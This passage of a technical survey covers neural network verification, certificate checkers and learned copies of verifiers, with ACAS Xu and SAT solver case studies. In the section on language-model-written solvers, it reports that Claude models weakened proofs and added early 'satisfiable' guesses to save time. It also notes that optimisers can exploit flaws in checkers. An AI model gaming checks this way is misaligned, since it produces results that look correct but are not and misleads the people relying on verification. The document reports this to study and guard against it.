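Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic, so it doesn't guarantee soundness, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge. One remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that another program can check. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways to shorten such proofs on the ACAS Xu networks and other examples. The ACAS Xu networks remain a standard test for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes 186 problems about them, with a limit of 116 seconds each. Other researchers calculate statistical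 bounds instead, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026).

Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of single outputs "only sanity checks". One wrong advisory may be harmless because the next comes a second later, but a series of advisories that each look reasonable can end in a collision.

### Checking the whole encounter

To prove that collisions can't happen, a verifier has to follow the aircraft and the advisories together over time. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for a simplified, open-source system called HorizontalCAS. They divided the possible states into 74 million cells, used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could output in each cell, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach a second later. They repeated this calculation until no new cells appeared.

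The networks gave the table's advisory only 97.9% of the time, but no near collision was reachable, so an imperfect copy can be provably safe. However, the proof assumed exact turns and speeds of 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder. It failed when the researchers allowed slight variation in the turns or made the two speeds equal.

*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that the original 45 networks prevented all collisions. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to provide one for the full range of speeds. They assumed conditions that favored the system, with perfect sensors, a drone that follows every advisory exactly and immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. A near collision means the aircraft are at the same altitude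 and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Divide all near-collision states into small groups by position, speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft have been at the same altitude throughout or are only just reaching it. The first attempt used 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
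3. Round those earlier states to a grid and run the networks on them. Keep only the states in which the network outputs the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the remaining states. If none remain, that group of collisions can't happen. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, the program has found a complete path from a permitted start to a collision.
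5. Replay that path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft don't collide, make the grid finer and start again.

Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs, so the program only has to run the networks, not analyse their internal structure. Bak and Tran prove that refining the grid eventually produces either a proof that the rounded system is safe or a collision in the original one.

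It produced collisions, usually within a minute. They published four examples:

| Drone's speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The drone starts turning as soon as the intruder is in range, but they still end up 309 feet apart |
| 114 | 1,100 | The drone turns into the intruder's path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft collide as they reach the same altitude, after 75 seconds |
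| 111 | 390 | The advisory switches from "weak left" to "strong right" late in the encounter |

In the second example, the drone is flying at about 78 miles per hour and the intruder at about 750. They start 61,462 feet apart at the same altitude, with the intruder behind the drone and slightly to its left. If the drone flew straight on, the intruder would cross behind it and pass about 4,250 feet to its right. But after seven seconds, the network outputs "weak right". Its advisories cause the collision by keeping the drone turning right for almost a minute, until the aircraft are 253.5 feet apart.

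Since most of the collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran next assumed that the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They then proved the rounded system safe, but only at the one-second intervals they checked. These speeds are higher than an airliner's normal cruising speed, and the original networks failed again at 964 feet per second.

Random simulation would have found some of these failures, but not the more extreme ones. Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million random encounters at the same altitude and found an average of 17 near collisions per batch. Over 100 batches, the drone's speed in these near collisions never exceeded 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a same-altitude collision at 882 feet per second.

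### The original table in the same encounters

Compression caused these collisions only if the original table would have avoided them, and no published test shows whether it would have. Bak and Tran didn't run the table on their examples. Boniol and colleagues had exact tables, but compared only single advisories and didn't simulate whole encounters.

Some of the failures may already have been in the table. In the noisy simulations, the table led to near collisions about as often as the networks did. For the first example, Bak and Tran suggest a longer range or an extra "do not turn" advisory, and the table has no such advisory either.

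The fourth example looks more like a compression error. Shortly before the collision, the intruder passes directly behind the drone, and the angle that gives its direction jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Both angles mean the same direction, so a table should have the same scores for both, but a network receives them as inputs at opposite ends of a range. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

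A simple test would be to place the aircraft at the published starting points and follow the table's advisories, preferably using the version of the table that the networks learned from.

### Repairs, monitors and exact compression

One response is to repair a network after training. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) describes tiny changes to the last layer of one ACAS Xu network that made it satisfy a required property in chosen regions. This helps when engineers know where the network is wrong, but it doesn't rule out collisions elsewhere. The last layer also affects the output for every other input, so they would have to recheck the network outside those regions.

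Julian and Kochenderfer instead lowered the penalty for alerts, computed a new table and trained new networks on it. The new networks alerted more often, and the proof of safety now held even with small variations in the turns. In their vertical system, a pilot who reacted three seconds late could end up in a near collision because the advice kept reversing. A simple rule against repeated reversals fixed this.

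A run-time monitor tracks the encounter without changing the network. Engineers have designed one for ACAS X that intervenes at the last moment at which a safe manoeuvre is still available. Its guarantee depends on the aircraft moving as the proof assumes.

Another option is to keep the table's entries wherever the network is wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*. They ran the trained networks on all of the roughly 39 million grid points and stored the correct advisory for each point a network got wrong. During flight, the system checks these stored advisories first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks were right on at least 97% of the points, and the combined system is right on all of them. It is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table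 for the horizontal system and more than ten times smaller for the vertical one.

This works because the table is finite, so engineers can check the network against it on every input. They couldn't do this for a network that copies a SAT solver that accepts formulas of any size. The method also preserves the table's mistakes, and it covers readings between grid points only if the system rounds them to the grid. The tables for the full ACAS X standards are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones Christensen and colleagues compressed.

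The neural copy may not be necessary. Boniol and colleagues compressed the tables exactly using binary decision diagrams, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions that store identical branches only once. For "(x and y) or (y and z)", for example, the first question can be whether y is true, and if it is false, no more questions are needed. Each 944-megabyte table shrank to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes, so all five fit easily on an older aircraft computer. The researchers checked the resulting program against every table entry, and on a desktop computer it took, on average, less than a third as long as the networks.

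Part of the reduction in size comes from storing only the best advisory, without the scores. ACAS Xu combines the scores to choose one advisory when there are several intruders, so the diagrams work only for encounters with a single intruder. Adding the scores would make the diagrams much larger.

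## Designs in which a network assists and a sound checker decides

Christensen and colleagues could correct all the errors in their aircraft networks in advance because the tables had only about 39 million grid points. A SAT solver or model checker has far too many possible inputs for that. The alternative is to check each answer as it arrives. Suppose a network is asked whether a property holds and produces a certificate, which a checker accepts only if it proves that the property holds. The combined system answers "holds" if the checker accepts the certificate and "unknown" otherwise.

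This system is sound whatever the network does, because the checker's test doesn't depend on where the certificate came from. This is true even if the network is badly trained, faces unfamiliar inputs or is controlled by an attacker. The network's errors slow the system down and make it less complete, because it answers "unknown" in some cases where it could have answered "holds". Users need to trust only the checker and the formal statement of the question.

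### Assignments and written proofs

The simplest certificate is a satisfying assignment, such as those Selsam and colleagues decoded from NeuroSAT. For unsat answers, conventional solvers write proofs, often in the DRAT format. Most lines of a DRAT proof add a clause that follows from earlier ones. To test such a line, the checker assumes that every literal in the new clause is false and works out the values this forces until it reaches a contradiction. The refutation of (x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y) and (not x or not y) described earlier takes two lines. The first adds (x), and the second adds the empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy.

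If a line fails the test, the checker rejects the proof and the formula remains undecided.

SAT Competition's *Output Format* requires every solver in the main track to write a proof for each unsat answer. The organisers test these proofs with checkers that other researchers have formally proved correct. Some contests are less strict. The French laboratory CRIL hosts a contest for solvers that handle weighted sums of true-or-false variables. In one part, the organisers test every satisfying assignment, but they question an unsat answer only if another solver has found a solution. CRIL's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that an unsat answer there "is not reliable".

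A network that answers "unsat" would have to write a proof too, as some of Tong and colleagues' models did in Lean. If users accept only proofs that Lean confirms, an invalid step can leave a problem unanswered but can't lead them to accept a wrong answer.

### A network as a ranking function

A network can also serve as the certificate itself. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) train a new network for each hardware design they want to verify. They train it on simulations of the design, not on a verifier's verdicts, so it isn't a learned copy of a verifier.

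One of their examples is a controller that counts the packets in a buffer. The count rises from 0 to 7, falls back to 0, and repeats. The buffer should become full again and again, so a violation would be an endless run in which the buffer is never full after some point. No finite test can rule this out, because the buffer might stop filling up after the test ends.

A proof can rule it out by giving each state a number:

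- if the count c is rising, the value is 8 − c;
- if the count c is falling, the value is 8 + c.

Just after the buffer has been full, the count is 6 and falling, so the value is 14. The value falls by one at every tick that starts with the buffer not full, reaching 8 when the buffer is empty and 1 when it is full again. It jumps back to 14 only when the count leaves 7. A violating run would eventually stop reaching 7, and from then on its value would have to keep falling forever. A whole number that never goes below 1 can't do that, so the buffer must eventually fill.

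A function like this is called a ranking function. To handle other specifications, Giacobbe and colleagues combine the system with an automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs. As with OCTAL's automata, a run is accepted if it visits an accepting state infinitely often. The ranking function V must meet two conditions for every move from a combined state s to a combined state s′:

- V(s) ≥ V(s′);
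- V(s) > V(s′) if s is an accepting state.

A violating run would make V fall infinitely often, which is impossible for whole numbers with a lower limit.

The network's task is to compute V. Giacobbe and colleagues train a tiny network, with hidden layers of eight and five units, until it meets both conditions on every simulated move. They then round its weights so that it uses only whole-number arithmetic, and have a solver search for a move that breaks a condition:

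(s → s′ is a legal move) and V(s) − a(s) < V(s′),

where a(s) is 1 if s is accepting and 0 otherwise. The solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic on fixed-length binary numbers, covers every possible move. If it answers "unsat", both conditions always hold and the system satisfies its specification. The formula describes only one tick of the clock, yet the conclusion covers endless runs.

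If the solver returns "sat", it also returns a move on which the network fails. For example, if the network gave 6 instead of 5 for a rising count of 3, the solver could return the move from 2 to 3, on which the value stays at 6. The program adds this move to the training data and retrains the network. An error in the network therefore leads to another round of training or, at worst, leaves the question undecided. Whole-number arithmetic also avoids the rounding differences that Szász and colleagues used to make verifiers give wrong results.

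Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks from ten families of hardware designs, with a limit of five hours per task. It completed 180, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool and, among academic model checkers, 117 for nuXmv and 57 for ABC. It failed all ten tasks for a video controller, where training got stuck. On one easy family, the conventional tools finished in under a second, while the neural method took a few minutes.

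The method can't confirm that a design is faulty. A faulty design has no valid ranking function, so the program keeps training until it quits or times out.

### Invariants for safety properties

Ranking functions prove *liveness* properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Most of the properties discussed so far are *safety* properties, which require that something bad never happens. The usual certificate for a safety property is an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and no bad state, and that no legal move leaves. For the two traffic lights described earlier, the set {red–red, green–red, red–green} is an invariant that rules out green–green.

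*Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to safety. Its network gives every state a number, and the invariant is the set of states whose number is at most some limit κ. A solver checks that every starting state is within the limit and that no move from a state within the limit increases the number, so the system can never leave the invariant. As before, the number must fall after each accepting state, so a single network can prove both safety and liveness.

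The invariant also helps when a system would violate a property only in states it can't reach. One example is a counter that starts at 0, rises to 63 and then returns to 0. The signal a is on while the count is below 60, and b is on when it is exactly 60. The property is that a stays on until b comes on. It would fail if the counter started at 61, where both signals are off, but the counter always passes 60 first. The original method had to find a ranking function that worked for all states, including unreachable ones, which the extended method can leave out.

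| Tasks | Number | Completed by the neural method | Completed by the best conventional tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness (2024 study) | 194 | 180 | 156 |
| Liveness (2025 study) | 219 | 192 | 180 |
| Safety (2025 study) | 206 | 190 | 206 |
| Safety and liveness combined (2025 study) | 209 | 172 | 154 |

The 2025 comparison used standard textbook designs and didn't include commercial tools. Two conventional tools completed every task that involved safety alone, so the neural method had no advantage on those tasks. On combined properties, it was at least 1,000 times faster than the fastest other tool for 36% of the tasks and the only one to finish within five hours for 18%. The method doesn't yet handle procedure calls or data structures that grow as the system runs.

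### Mathematical proofs that Lean accepts

With Lean, people can accept mathematical proofs from AI systems they don't trust. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that computers usually do the checking.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, that proof came with a Lean certificate, but some of the others didn't. Aaronson added that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found much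 of the written proof unclear.

OpenAI also used Lean for its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026). In November, Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Reading it at one line per second without a break would take about 200 days.

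Mathematicians can know that a theorem with a Lean certificate is true without following its proof, as long as they trust Lean's kernel and check that the formal theorem, including its definitions and any extra axioms, matches the original conjecture. This check is usually far less work than reading the proof. If a model makes a mistake in a proof, Lean rejects the proof and the model can try again.

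### Networks that guide a search

A network can also suggest what a solver should examine next and leave all the logic to the solver. When a SAT solver branches on a variable, it considers both values, so the order in which it picks variables doesn't affect the verdict. But it can greatly affect the time. A simple backtracking solver that branches on x first can refute the four clauses above with just two branches. If the formula also contains ten unrelated variables and the solver branches on those first, it has to repeat the refutation in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases. (Modern solvers avoid most of this repetition by learning new clauses from each contradiction.)

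In 2019, Selsam and Nikolaj Bjørner used a simplified version of NeuroSAT in this way. Their network, NeuroCore, predicts which variables appear in the formula's unsatisfiable core, a subset of the clauses that is contradictory on its own. The solver periodically replaces its own variable scores with these predictions. With NeuroCore, MiniSat solved 10% more of the 2018 competition formulas within the usual time limit, and Glucose solved 11% more.

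Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, applied the idea to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. Like Reluplex, Marabou sometimes has to consider separately the cases where a hidden unit is "on" and "off". Swisa and Katz trained a network to choose the next unit. It first imitated hand-written rules and then learned from its own attempts, with a larger penalty the more of the possible search a choice made necessary. They tested it on the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of one hour per question:

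| Rule for choosing the next unit | Safety properties: average time | Safety properties: timeouts | Robustness: average time | Robustness: timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 693 s | 23 | 328 s | 122 |
| Polarity | 771 s | 27 | 349 s | 144 |
| BaBSR | 776 s | 25 | 377 s | 176 |
| Pseudo-Impact | 1,347 s | 63 | 750 s | 563 |

(The robustness questions ask whether a network's advisory stays the same under small changes to its input.)

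Swisa and Katz report that the learned rule reduced the average time on the robustness questions by 5.88% compared with the best hand-written rule and by 56.20% compared with the worst. A user who already had the best rule would save about 6% on robustness and 10% on the safety properties. This can still be worthwhile, because training took about two hours, and saving 20 seconds on each of nearly 3,000 robustness questions adds up to about 17 hours.

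A bad suggestion only slows the search, as long as the solver still considers both cases of every split. If the network also decided when to abandon a branch, as Phua and colleagues' transformers did, a mistake could make the search miss a solution.

### Networks with a proved error bound

The next design checks the finished network once instead of checking each of its answers. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, do this with networks that copy the system being verified, not the verifier. The system is a machine whose state x changes at a rate f(x), where f is a complicated formula. They train a network N to approximate f, and then have a solver search the whole region of interest for a state where

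‖f(x) − N(x)‖ > ε.

If the solver finds such a state, they add it to the training data and continue training. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the network's error is at most ε everywhere in the region, which no number of tests could establish.

They then consider an imaginary machine that changes at the rate N(x) + d, where d is any disturbance of size at most ε. The real machine's behaviour is one of the possibilities, because

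f(x) = N(x) + (f(x) − N(x)),

and the part in brackets is never larger than ε. Therefore, if no disturbance can bring the imaginary machine into danger, the real machine is safe.

The imaginary machine is easier to verify because N consists of flat pieces, while f is curved. Suppose f(x) = x² between 0 and 1. A network with one straight piece, N(x) = x, is wrong by up to 0.25. Two pieces that meet at x = 0.5 reduce the largest error to 0.0625, but the verifier then has two cases to follow. If the error bound is too loose, the imaginary machine may reach a dangerous state even though the real one can't, so an inaccurate network can cause false alarms but not missed violations.

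Abate and colleagues found that this method performed about as well as Flow*, an established tool, on standard models. It also worked on some models that Flow* couldn't handle, whose rate of change varies infinitely steeply at some point. Models in this field are still small, and the largest in its annual competition had only seven variables.

A network that copies a verifier's numerical scores would need the same kind of error bound to be sound, but that bound would be much harder to prove. Here f is an explicit formula that a solver can compare with the network, whereas a verifier's score is the result of a long computation, all of which the comparison would have to include.

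If the list of possible inputs is short, a program can check the network on every one. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* does this for part of a network the size of GPT-2, an early language model. The task is to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark, and that part of the network chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts in the list. The check also proved that small changes to the part's final internal state would never alter its choice. The whole check took 67 seconds.

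The guarantee covers only the 1,280 prompts, and a solver found an error on a prompt outside that set. The verified network had also been rebuilt, with short programs replacing some of its learned parts, because attempts to verify parts found in an ordinary network had failed. In a much smaller model, ordinary retraining after such a replacement restored the right answers but taught the network to bypass the new program. Anyone who retrains a verified network therefore has to verify it again.

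### Solvers written by language models

Language models can also write or improve the solver itself. The resulting program contains no neural network and can output assignments and proofs like any other solver.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, gave Claude models five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition and had them produce improved versions over 70 rounds. Each version first had to run correctly on 115 easy formulas. It then solved harder formulas with known answers, while separate programs checked every assignment and DRAT proof. Yu and colleagues measured speed only for versions that passed. The best version solved 347 formulas from the 2025 competition, which they hadn't used during development, while that year's winner solved 334 on the same computers.

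The checks were necessary because four versions gave wrong answers or invalid proofs, and 11 crashed on some formulas. In an early trial without fixed rules about correctness, some of the models' changes were meant to save time by stopping early and predicting that a formula was satisfiable, and others weakened the proofs. No version that passed the checks gave a wrong answer on the competition formulas, but this doesn't guarantee correct answers on new formulas, so a user still has to check the proof before relying on a new unsat answer.

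Writing a fast solver may be easier for a language model than writing one that explains its answers. In *LLM2SMT*, Janota and Olšák (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write all the code for a solver that handles formulas about equality, such as "if a = b, then f(a) = f(b)". This solver settled 7,468 standard problems, nearly as many as the mature solvers z3 (7,500) and cvc5 (7,494).

Janota and Olšák also had the model add Lean proofs for unsat answers. Lean confirmed only 285 of 4,169, or about 7%. Most of the others failed because Lean couldn't complete a step or ran out of time, so the failures don't mean the answers were wrong. But users have to rely on testing for the unconfirmed answers. During development, testing had revealed a bug that made the solver treat "true" and "false" as equal and give wrong unsat answers.

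### The length of proofs

Even with a perfect checker, some unsat answers are impractical to certify because their proofs are too long. Janota and Olšák describe a simple case. Suppose there are n steps, and at each step i one of two things is true:

- xᵢ = zᵢ and zᵢ = xᵢ₊₁, or
- xᵢ = vᵢ and vᵢ = xᵢ₊₁.

The formula also requires x₁ ≠ xₙ₊₁. It is unsatisfiable, because both options at each step make xᵢ equal to xᵢ₊₁, so x₁ must equal xₙ₊₁. But the usual kind of solver for such problems can use only equations that already appear in the formula, and "xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁" doesn't, so the solver has to refute all 2ⁿ combinations of options separately. For n = 100, that is about 10³⁰ cases. A solver that may add the missing equations can prove this in 100 short steps.

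Claude found this shortcut after Janota and Olšák described the problem and asked for a way around it, and its solver then settled these formulas instantly. Using networks to find useful extra steps is promising because the checker rejects any wrong suggestion. However, Claude had trouble expressing the shortcut as a Lean proof until the researchers wrote an example.

The pigeonhole problem shows the same effect in SAT. In 1985, Armin Haken proved that resolution needs proofs of length exponential in n to show that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes. Stephen Cook had already found short proofs that introduce new variables, a step that DRAT allows. But unless NP = coNP, no proof format can give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof, so a better format or network can't remove the problem entirely.

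Even proofs of manageable length take up a lot of space. CRIL (2026) reports that the solvers in its 2026 contest generated more than 5 terabytes of proofs.

### The cost and reliability of checking

Checking can take as long as solving. For the Pythagorean triples problem, solving took about 4.4 years of processor time and checking the proof took about four. On 97% of the tasks in the 2024 study of neural model checking, the solver took longer to check the network than the program took to train it, so a faster network would have made little difference.

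Developers at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) entered two versions of their solver Mallob in the 2026 SAT Competition. The version that checked proofs while it ran performed significantly worse, according to KIT (2026). That version also used a different underlying solver, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

A checker can contain bugs too, although it is usually much smaller than a solver and therefore easier to verify. Mistakes in the formal specification are harder to detect, because no checker can compare it with what people meant. For example, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification "the output list is in order". Errors can also occur when a problem is translated for the checker. Janota and Olšák's solver gives Lean the assumptions of each problem as axioms, and Lean confirms that they lead to a contradiction. If the solver gave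 Lean a wrong axiom, Lean could accept a proof that a satisfiable formula is unsatisfiable.

Such flaws matter more when a powerful program searches for anything the checker will accept. The program may find a flaw in the checker or the specification before it finds a real proof, just as a program that optimises designs against a learned copy may find errors in the copy.

### Checking answers without certificates

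In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed a way of checking answers that come without a certificate. Their checker asks the same program further questions and compares the answers. It must do two things, each with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes:

- accept the answer if the program is right on every input;
- reject the answer if it is wrong.

If the answer is right but the program makes mistakes elsewhere, the checker may accept or reject it.

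Suppose a program decides whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their nodes, and it answers "different" for graphs G and H. To test this answer, the checker secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its node names, and runs the program on the result and G. If G and H are different, a correct program's answer always matches the checker's pick. If they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no information about the pick, so the program's answer has only a 50% chance of matching it. A wrong "different" therefore has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

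Such a method would be very useful for "unsat" answers. "Sat" answers are easy to check because the checker can build an assignment by asking about one variable at a time, as in Karp and Lipton's proof. Whether SAT has such a checker for both answers remained an open question for decades, and the answer is the same for every NP-complete problem.

Surprisingly, a harder problem does have one. Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to check claims about *how many* satisfying assignments a formula has. The clause (x or y), for example, has three. The method turns it into the expression

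1 − (1 − x)(1 − y),

which is 1 for each satisfying assignment and 0 for the other one. Adding up its values for all four assignments gives 3.

1. The checker asks for the sum over both values of y, with x left open. The correct answer is p(x) = x + 1.
2. It confirms that p(0) + p(1) equals the claimed total. Here, 1 + 2 = 3.
3. It picks a random number for x, such as 5, and calculates the sum directly. The result is 6, which matches p(5).

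If the program falsely reports that there are no solutions, it must supply a different line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to zero, such as 2x − 1. This line meets the correct one only at x = 2, so a checker that picks x at random from a million numbers has at most a one-in-a-million chance of missing the error. For larger formulas, the checker replaces the variables with random numbers one by one.

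A checker could use this method to test a network's claim that a formula has zero solutions and is therefore unsatisfiable. The small remaining risk of error comes from the checker's random choices, so the guarantee holds for every formula, not just typical ones. But counting solutions appears to be much harder than deciding whether one exists, and the network must give at least 200 exact answers for a formula with 200 variables. If each answer independently had a 99% chance of being right, all 200 would be right only about 13% of the time.

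## Whether a learned copy can replace a safety check

A small checker can make a network's answers sound, but only if the network supplies a certificate or answers many follow-up questions correctly. If a learned copy gives only a one-bit verdict, how far its users should rely on it depends on what they would do without it and on whether anything else examines the designs it passes.

### The case for replacement

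Researchers who propose learned copies generally accept that the copies aren't sound, but argue that a sound verdict is often unavailable anyway. On a large software project, the model checker may still be running when the developers need an answer, so they rely on tests or release the software unchecked. Mukherjee and Yin write that in such cases "only ML-based [model checkers] can provide a practical solution".

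Suppose a team has 10,000 designs, of which 3,000 are faulty. Its copy catches 80% of the faulty designs and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. The copy then passes 600 faulty designs and 6,650 good ones, so 8.3% of the designs it passes are faulty. With no check at all, the figure would be 30%, so the copy is a big improvement for a team that has no other option.

Real-time monitoring is the other main use. A network like those of Phan and colleagues can produce a result in time for a machine to switch to a failsafe mode, while a model checker usually can't. The researchers' region-by-region tests also help developers identify where the machine can safely rely on the network. If the machine had no such monitor before, a missed violation leaves it no worse off, as long as nobody relaxes other precautions because of the monitor.

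### Designs that the verifier can't settle

The main objection is that nobody can measure the copy's accuracy on the designs where a team most needs it. Suppose the verifier settles 8,000 of the 10,000 designs and times out on the other 2,000. The team can measure the 80% detection rate only on the 8,000. If 30% of the hard designs are faulty too, and the copy catches only half of those, it passes 300 faulty designs and 1,330 good ones. About 18% of the hard designs it passes would then be faulty, and the team couldn't tell this from its test results.

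Such a drop is plausible because, in the experiments with SAT solvers, the networks usually got worse as formulas grew. A team could let the verifier run for weeks on a small sample of hard designs, but the hardest would still have no label. The team could also plant faults in large designs, as SoundnessBench did for neural network verifiers. This directly measures missed violations at any size, though planted faults may be easier or harder to detect than the ones engineers make by accident.

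Ordinary testing also gives developers evidence that a bare verdict from a learned copy does not. A failed test gives them a run they can replay and debug, and a passed test at least shows that the system behaved correctly on that run. A team that drops some of its tests because the copy outputs "holds" may end up with less assurance than before.

The objection is much weaker for real-time monitors. Phan and colleagues could label any state of their pendulum by simulating a few seconds of motion. Conventional analysis is too slow to run while such a machine is operating, but developers can spend months on it beforehand and label as many states as they like. A learned copy is therefore much better suited to monitoring one machine than to serving as a general-purpose checker for designs that no verifier can handle.

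### Three ways to use the same copy

The team could rely on the copy alone, use it as a filter and run the verifier on every design it passes, or use it only to decide which designs to verify first. The same copy gives very different results in these three uses. The table assumes that the verifier finishes on every design and is always right.

| | Copy alone | Copy as a filter | Copy sets the order |
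|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier runs | 0 | 7,250 | 10,000 |
| Faulty designs accepted | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Good designs accepted | 6,650 | 6,650 | 7,000 |
| Good designs rejected | 350 | 350 | 0 |

As a filter, the copy saves 27.5% of the verifier runs and lets no faults through. However, it also flags 350 good designs, which the team discards or reworks unnecessarily. The team could rescue them by running the verifier on the flagged designs as well, but then it would not save any verifier runs.

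A sound filter can't save much more than this. The verifier has to examine every design the team accepts, so even a perfect copy would save only the 3,000 runs on faulty designs. When faults are rare, a filter saves few runs. If 1% of the designs were faulty, the copy would flag 80 faulty designs and 495 good ones, which would save less than 6% of the runs. Of the flagged designs, 86% would be good.

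The filter can also save a smaller share of the time than of the runs, because verifiers often find a bug faster than they prove there isn't one. If a faulty design takes ten minutes and a good one takes an hour, verifying all 10,000 takes 7,500 hours. The filter saves 750 hours, or 10%.

Running the verifier only on the designs that the copy flags doesn't catch the 600 faulty designs that the copy passes. It takes just 2,750 runs and clears the 350 good designs that the copy wrongly flags.

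Using the copy to choose which designs to verify first helps most when time is short. With time for 2,750 verifier runs, a team finds 2,400 faults if it starts with the designs the copy flags, compared with about 825 if it picks designs at random. A team that needs 1,000 verified designs quickly would need about 1,090 runs if it starts with the designs the copy passes, compared with about 1,430 in random order. If the verifier eventually examines every design, the final verdicts are the same in any order.

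Prediction can also save time within a single verification problem. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers that split a hard question about a neural network into easier ones. The verifier scores each smaller question, and a positive score means that the property holds there. Splitting a question further usually raises the score, so the standard method splits once, runs the verifier, and repeats until the score is positive.

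Ren and colleagues instead estimate how fast the score is rising, predict how many splits are needed, and run the verifier at that point. On 500 problems about image-recognition networks, their search methods reduced the average time by 17–30%. They use simple extrapolation, but a learned network could make the prediction instead. A wrong prediction would only lead to extra verifier runs.

A filter doesn't help with designs on which the verifier times out, and a better order helps only if it speeds up the verifier enough to finish. The argument for replacing the verifier is mostly about these designs, but the two sound arrangements mainly save time on problems that a team could already solve.

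### Learned Bloom filters

Database researchers have already combined a fallible model with a fallback that removes its dangerous errors. A Bloom filter is a compact record of a set, such as a browser's list of a million dangerous web addresses. The record is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an address, a program applies k fixed formulas to it, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an address, the program applies the same formulas and checks the bits at the resulting positions. If any of them is 0, the address can't be on the list.

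If all k positions contain a 1, the address is probably on the list, but other addresses may have set those bits. When a share ρ of the bits are 1, a Bloom filter wrongly flags a harmless address with a probability of about ρᵏ, which is 1 in 128 when half the bits are set and k = 7. It always flags an address that is on the list.

A learned Bloom filter adds a model that gives each address y a score f(y). *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures* (2018) defines the procedure as follows:

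1. If f(y) is at least a threshold τ, answer "on the list".
2. Otherwise, look y up in a backup Bloom filter and give the backup's answer.

The backup contains every listed address that the model scores below τ, so the combination never misses one, however bad the model is. If the model wrongly accepts a share p of harmless addresses and the backup has a false-alarm rate of F, the overall false-alarm rate is

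p + (1 − p) · F.

With p and F both at 0.5%, this comes to about 1%. An ordinary Bloom filter with that rate needs about 1.2 megabytes for a million addresses. If the model recognises half of them, the backup stores only the other 500,000, which takes about 0.7 megabytes. The learned version is smaller as long as the model is under 0.5 megabytes.

The false-alarm rate depends on which addresses people look up, so it can rise if their habits change or if someone deliberately picks addresses that confuse the model, but neither can cause a miss. *Cascaded Learned Bloom Filter for Optimizing Model-Filter Size Balance and Fast Rejection* (2025) describes two later designs that also can't miss. One puts another ordinary filter in front of the model, and the other uses several backup filters for different ranges of scores.

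A learned copy of a verifier could also have a backup containing all the faulty designs that it misses, but building the backup is difficult. *Algorithms with Predictions* (2020) explains that the program that builds it has to find the model's misses in advance, and that both the set and the model must then stay fixed. To find the 600 misses, a team would have to run the verifier on all 10,000 designs, and the backup still wouldn't contain a new faulty design. The method suits a finite set of questions that people ask repeatedly, which is why Christensen and colleagues could use stored corrections for the aircraft tables, but it doesn't suit a verifier that has to check new designs every day.

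### Aviation's rules for tools

Aviation regulators have long dealt with software tools that can miss errors. The main standard for software on aircraft is DO-178C. Its companion DO-330 covers the tools developers use, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. In *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognises all three as an acceptable way to comply with European rules. Developers may use another way if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it, so the rules don't exclude learned copies outright.

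Under these standards, a developer may have to *qualify* a tool, which means producing evidence that it works well enough for its intended use. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarises the three criteria:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, such as code generators, because they could insert an error.
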